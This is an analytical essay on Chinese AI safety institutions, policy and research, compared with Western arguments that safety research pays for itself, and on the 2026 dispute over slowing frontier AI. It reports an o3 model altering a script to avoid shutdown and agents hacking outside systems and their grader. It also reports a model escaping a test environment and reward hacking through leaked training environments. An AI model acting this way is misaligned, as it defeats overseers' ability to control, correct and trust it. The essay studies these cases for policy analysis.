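Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network and puts development before safety. At the World AI Conference that July, the association held the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse biological, chemical and nuclear materials. Companies at the conference,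 including five that had not signed the 2024 commitments, signed a new version that included a promise to strengthen assessment of misuse "in frontier fields".

The Association seems to have done more to bring researchers together and represent them abroad than to test models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the Association's experts might influence China's leaders. Geopolitechs expected the new World AI Cooperation Organization to replace the Association as China's main body for AI safety governance. That would be a loss for research, since the new organisation's priorities do not include common safety tests.

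In the autumn of 2026 several companies went well beyond their commitments. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish a system card with outside evaluations of frontier risks, an 81-page document for its Hy4 model. Thorbecke also reports that DeepSeek hired outside evaluators to check V4 Pro for signs that people could lose control of it, and that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking. Zhipu (Z.AI) reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

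Z.AI also helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models. Three of the eight contributors named in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) work for the company, and the other five work for Concordia AI. Z.AI is known for its open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules that still allow them. It also knows better than most outsiders which safeguards are practical.

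CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a safety community in China and are looking for partners and donations, so they have some reason to stress a shortage of staff. But they also teach employees of several labs and hear from them about staffing.

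They themselves study reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training task without doing it. They report that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi published for one model leaked information through records of earlier code changes, which could let a model find the solution instead of working it out. They write that labs leave such faults in place because project leaders want their senior researchers to make models more capable and think delay would be too great a disadvantage.

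### Whether policy leads or follows

Chinese papers on loss of control often came before the official documents on the subject, which suggests that the documents were not driving the research. In May 2024, Concordia AI reported growing Chinese work on "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. TC260 included both in its description of loss of control four months later. Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing models for deception in July 2025, and TC260 listed the deception of evaluators as a defect of models in September 2026.

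Emergency planning followed a similar course. In September 2024 an international group of AI experts called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Its members included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. TC260 drafted emergency guidelines that December, AI entered the national emergency plan in February 2025, and Xi asked for early warning and emergency response in April. Officials may have had the same worry independently, so the order of events does not prove that the experts persuaded them.

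The experts can at least make their views heard, because Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At its first meeting in 2026, he asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise each other's evaluations. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the police ministry's research institute and other security bodies. When TC260 names a line of research that Zhou's laboratory already pursues, it is hard to tell whether the policy is encouraging the laboratory or the laboratory is shaping the policy.

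Chinese researchers also follow an international agenda. A Beijing laboratory has "superalignment" in its name, a term OpenAI had already used for one of its research teams, and American researchers built both of the biology tests mentioned above. Yao, Xue and Concordia AI's Brian Tse sit on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk. Interest extends beyond specialists. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), an influential Chinese technology account earnestly summarised a long essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after he published it in January 2026.

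Companies do other safety research for commercial reasons. A model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product, so DeepSeek has a reason to work on reward hacking regardless of government policy. Alibaba's report on its safety measures, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, covers alignment, attacks by its own testers and content screening. Only the screening is clearly a response to Chinese rules, since the other measures help any company that sells AI to businesses.

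The companies' change of behaviour in late 2026 is harder to explain. TC260 had just published its warning about models that deceive their testers, officials were announcing an AI law, and the debate abroad was intensifying. Thorbecke gives weight to both domestic and foreign pressure. Moonshot also had its own reason, because Kimi K3 had got past the restrictions of a British test environment in August. With so many causes within a few months, nobody can say how much the policy contributed.

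A lack of outside scrutiny is a likelier explanation than Chinese policy for the stagnation that Concordia AI's platform found in loss-of-control safety. Customers and journalists quickly notice when a chatbot helps a criminal, but they have few ways to notice that a model is becoming harder to supervise. China does require safeguards against bad content and nothing comparable for control, but the platform also tracks American models, which Chinese rules hardly affect.

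Policy most clearly affects the work that companies must do before they can sell a chatbot. Its main contribution so far to research on loss of control may be to give researchers permission to do it. A professor who applies to study how AI could escape human control can now cite Xi. The citation is useful even though it is not clear that China's leaders mean by "loss of control" what the international safety community means by "alignment risk", as DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech points out.

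Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators go beyond permitting this work and require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to specific safeguards if a model becomes dangerously capable. They argue that this would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing emergency system, so officials would not have to create a new one. A company with five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction would probably have to hire more, whether or not its project leaders thought the delay worthwhile.

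## Comparison with the Western argument that safety research is a joint product

A rule that required tests for catastrophic risks would force companies to do research they now neglect. In his 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", Rosenblatt tried persuasion instead, arguing that such research pays for itself. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some research makes AI both safer and more useful.
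2. Reliable AI gives a country economic and military advantages.
3. So a government that cares only for its own citizens should fund this research.

A minister can accept the argument without caring about foreigners or future generations, and without believing that AI could escape human control. It also suits a government that dislikes regulation, because it is a case for spending money rather than restricting companies.

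### Rosenblatt's evidence

Rosenblatt's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. Researchers developed the method partly to steer AI systems whose goals are hard to write down. OpenAI then used it to turn a model that often ignored requests into ChatGPT. Rosenblatt credits RLHF with adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI, and whatever the exact sum, the commercial benefit is hard to dispute.

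He also describes a test by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model altered a script to avoid being switched off in 79 of 100 trials. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so 7 per cent of the time. Customers would not want to buy an agent that disables its off switch, and no army could rely on one, so in this case making the agent more controllable also makes it more useful.

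RLHF shows that safety research can be a joint product, but not that most of it is. The method works because people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Oversight research deals with cases where they can't, and few customers need such research yet.

More reliable AI may not mean fewer accidents either. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day and it fails at 1 per cent of them, or 100. If research halves the failure rate and the company, now more confident, gives the agent 30,000 tasks a day, it will fail at 150. The company may still be better off, but the public may not be if some of those tasks involve a power grid.

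Governments that accept the claim about military advantage also have a reason for secrecy. A country that learned how to control powerful AI before its rivals might keep the method to itself, leaving its rivals' systems as dangerous as before.

Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, so he has an interest in the spending he recommends. His argument doesn't depend on his mistaken claim about China's $8.2 billion fund, but without it the essay loses much of its urgency.

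### What Washington and London adopted

The White House adopted much of the same reasoning in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. It said that even developers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work, which makes the systems hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It argued that breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the United States get more out of them. The White House asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but set no budget for it.

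The passage is in the American plan's chapter on speeding up innovation. Chinese planners usually put safety among the safeguards near the end of their plans, so the American plan is closer to treating safety research as a joint product, at least in its text.

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change is almost lost in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

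The new names do not show that the research stopped. In July 2025 the British institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. It is much smaller than China's AI investment fund, but it is at least meant for safety research.

The American centre's new duties included protecting American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation. TC260 likewise lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Both bodies work on safety and also defend their country's industry against another government's rules.

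President Trump's remarks rest on different reasoning. In November 2026 he told *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails but did not want regulation to leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was treating safety rules as a handicap in a race. He also said, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions; it has filing rules for chatbots.

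*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he said in September that winning the race would itself help with the risks. This is close to Xiao Qian's remark that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity. Both remarks make safety depend on development, and neither gives a reason to fund safety research in particular.

A government can still hold both American positions, paying for research that makes AI more useful while opposing rules that slow companies down. China does nearly the opposite, since its rules are much stricter and dedicated grants for safety research are hard to find.

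### A funding decision with invented numbers

Suppose an official can afford to fund two of four research projects that cost the same. Experts have scored how much each would help the economy, state security and the reduction of catastrophic risk. The scores are invented for this example. The official adds each project's first two scores to its third score multiplied by a weight, which expresses how much catastrophic risk matters to the government. At a weight of 0.5, for example, agent control scores 5 + 3 + (0.5 × 4) = 10. The two highest totals at each weight are in bold.

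| Project | Economy | State security | Catastrophic risk | Total at weight 0 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing hallucination | 8 | 1 | 1 | **9** | 9.5 | 10 |
| Content filtering | 2 | 8 | 0 | **10** | **10** | 10 |
| Control of agents | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | **10** | **12** |
| Oversight of superhuman systems | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6.5 | **11** |

If an official gives no weight to catastrophic risk, they fund work on hallucination and content filtering. Once that weight exceeds one third, they replace the work on hallucination with work on agent control. They fund work on oversight only when the weight exceeds eight ninths.

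Agent control is the joint product here, since it does fairly well on safety and on benefits to the economy and the state. But when safety has a weight of 0, agent control gets no funding, because two other projects do more for the economy and the state. Rosenblatt's premises show that such research has national benefits, but his conclusion also requires those benefits to exceed what the same money could buy elsewhere.

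A defender of the argument could reply that governments should pay for what companies won't. Chatbot companies already have commercial reasons to reduce hallucination. If companies would do half of the profitable work in every project anyway, public money adds only half of each economy score. At a weight of 0, the totals become 5 for hallucination, 9 for filtering, 5.5 for agent control and 1.5 for oversight, so agent control now gets a place without any concern for catastrophe. I think this is the better version of the joint-product argument, but it needs evidence about what companies leave undone, which neither Rosenblatt nor the White House supplied.

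Oversight gets no such help. It depends on a government that either cares about catastrophe or classifies oversight as something else it cares about. Since the Party has its own reasons to fear uncontrollable AI, a Chinese official could reasonably count oversight as state security. If its security score rose from 1 to 9, its total at a weight of 0 would be 10, level with filtering and ahead of hallucination. The breadth of *anquan* often blurs priorities, but here it could lead the government to fund research that the Western argument leaves out.

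Even a selfish government should give safety some weight, because a catastrophe would kill its own citizens too. But it would give safety less weight than a government that valued all lives equally, since most of the people the research protects live elsewhere. China has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so including everyone would multiply the number of people counted by roughly six for China and 24 for the United States. A purely national argument therefore leaves out more of the benefit for the United States than for China. It also gives each government a reason to wait for the other to fund the research.

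### Better models and more trusting users

Both traditions define safety broadly enough to include national interests. The American plan concentrates on how models behave and on attacks and weapons, while Chinese policy adds political content and chip supplies. The American plan also has political elements. In it, the White House asked officials to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and wanted federal agencies to buy only models free of "ideological bias". An American company that fails to meet the purchasing requirement loses government customers, whereas a Chinese company that fails the content tests may lose the whole public market.

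The Singaporean broadcaster CNA contrasts an American debate about whether AI could threaten humanity with the view of Chinese policymakers, who largely see AI as powerful but governable. This contrast fits American researchers and company heads better than it fits the US president, who also thinks the risks are manageable.

The two traditions also differ on how one activity could produce both safety and growth. In Rosenblatt's account, research improves the model, and customers pay for a better product. In the Chinese argument, people adopt products they trust, so growth depends on what they believe about the product. Wen Yuheng, for example, claimed in September 2026 that following TC260's framework wins users' trust. A company could earn that trust with careful paperwork, without changing its model.

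In the interview printed by Huaqiaowang (华侨网), Wen mainly treats safety and innovation as opposing goals. Wen's proposal to match safety measures to the risk is therefore a flexible trade-off between them rather than a joint product.

Wen's other remark, that innovation without safety is not necessarily effective innovation, is more useful if it refers to society's gains and losses rather than a company's, and Wen does mention "social effects" at this point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an app earns its developer 100 million yuan a year and helps fraudsters steal 130 million from the public. A ban would cost the developer 100 million but leave the country 30 million better off. On this reading, Wen gives the state a reason to regulate companies that profit from unsafe products, while Rosenblatt's argument is meant for cases in which the company profits from safety.

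The West also has an argument from reputation, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This rewards companies for going beyond the rules, whereas the companies Wen describes earn trust by following an official text. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. He admits that the approach works best for a leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

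Chinese officials usually say that everyone should benefit. Wen says that China applies the same people-centred standard of safety at home and abroad. The American plan is openly about American advantage, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Anthropic's reason is that AI could soon help such governments repress their citizens and change the balance of power.

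China's official policy describes sharing in more generous terms than the Western argument does, but neither side is consistently more open in practice. Amodei's race to the top relies on companies publishing safety methods that rivals, including Chinese ones, can adopt. Chinese companies release many models openly, but most have published few safety results. Despite the Chinese government's promise to help all humanity, a foreigner who wants to make an AI system safer may therefore learn more from an American company that hopes to stay ahead of China than from a Chinese company.

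Rosenblatt's argument covers only research that serves both safety and development, so it gives little guidance when the two conflict. Chinese doctrine at least assumes that conflicts will arise, though it leaves officials to settle them.

### The dispute over slowing down

Such a conflict arose on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

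In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into outside systems. Amodei writes that the agents acted as a devoted group, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

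In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He still thinks, as he has long argued, that safety and commercial success can go together, but he no longer thinks that investment in safety is enough without slower progress.

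Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify that they comply.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He wanted a crackdown on distillation as well, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) reported that he expected these measures to widen America's lead significantly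 over the next three to five years.

Beijing's reply was hostile. The commerce ministry took the essay as more proof that the United States sought technological hegemony, and Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that, when asked about the essay, he said fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

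State media and scholars gave the fullest reasons. *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in a commentary summarised in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Chinese text, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), accepts that rapid progress has brought a real danger of loss of control, which all humanity shares. It objects that shutting China out would raise both the cost of trial and error and that danger, and that controlling the pace in this way no longer serves a purpose.

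Others questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains in value and political importance when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation. Wen called the American position one-sided and said that China's progress in AI did not necessarily threaten American security.

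The Chinese government and Amodei agreed on more of the facts than this exchange suggests. Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing was issuing its own warnings at the same time. On the day Guo complained of fear-mongering, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework. It warns about self-improving AI and about AI escaping from test environments, which are essentially Amodei's two reasons.

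The call for a slowdown had not come from the American government either. Trump rejected the idea within a day or so and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings.

| | Slow the most advanced AI? | Restrict China's access to chips? | Talk about safety with the other country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes, with verification |
| Trump administration | No | Yes | Yes, through a dialogue and an incident channel |
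| Chinese government | Has not offered to | No | Yes, through the same dialogue and channel |

The side that is behind might refuse even an equal slowdown because it would stay behind for longer. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind American ones. If both halve their speed, the Chinese labs will need twelve months instead of six to reach today's American level. Chip controls would lengthen that delay further, so Beijing has good reason to distrust the offer. If only the American labs halve their speed, the Chinese labs will catch up in a year, which gives Amodei good reason to insist on verification.

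*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, who put Beijing's question more directly. She asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China to cooperate on the safety of advanced AI while restricting its computing power.

*Global Times* goes too far in calling it a delusion to contain China and discuss safety at the same time. During the Cold War, the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union and still signed treaties with it to limit nuclear weapons. But those treaties limited both sides' missiles when their arsenals were roughly comparable. Amodei's conditions would hold back China's AI first and seek a shared limit afterwards, so China would give up more.

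The attacks on Amodei's motives are weaker. Anthropic may well profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine those restrictions closely. But that does not make the July break-in less serious, and TC260 has no financial interest in Anthropic. Amodei's critics in Beijing also didn't say how else the world should gain time if AI improves itself faster than people can learn to control it.

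The summit later that month did not address the pace of AI development. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and that this was China's position too. He was at best partly right about China, since Xi called for human control during the visit. The official statements on the new dialogue and incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain no limit on development.

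In November, Amodei welcomed the channel but still supported export controls. He also ruled out a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Any agreed slowdown would need inspectors, since a lab can train a model without telling anyone. Amodei's outside evaluators could inspect American companies, but China has not proposed anything similar. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese lab would see the kind of data that Chen's ministry tries to keep from foreign intelligence agencies. Labs in San Francisco would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, days after the FBI and other agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of American models. These security concerns would make it harder for either government to check whether the other was keeping its safety promises.
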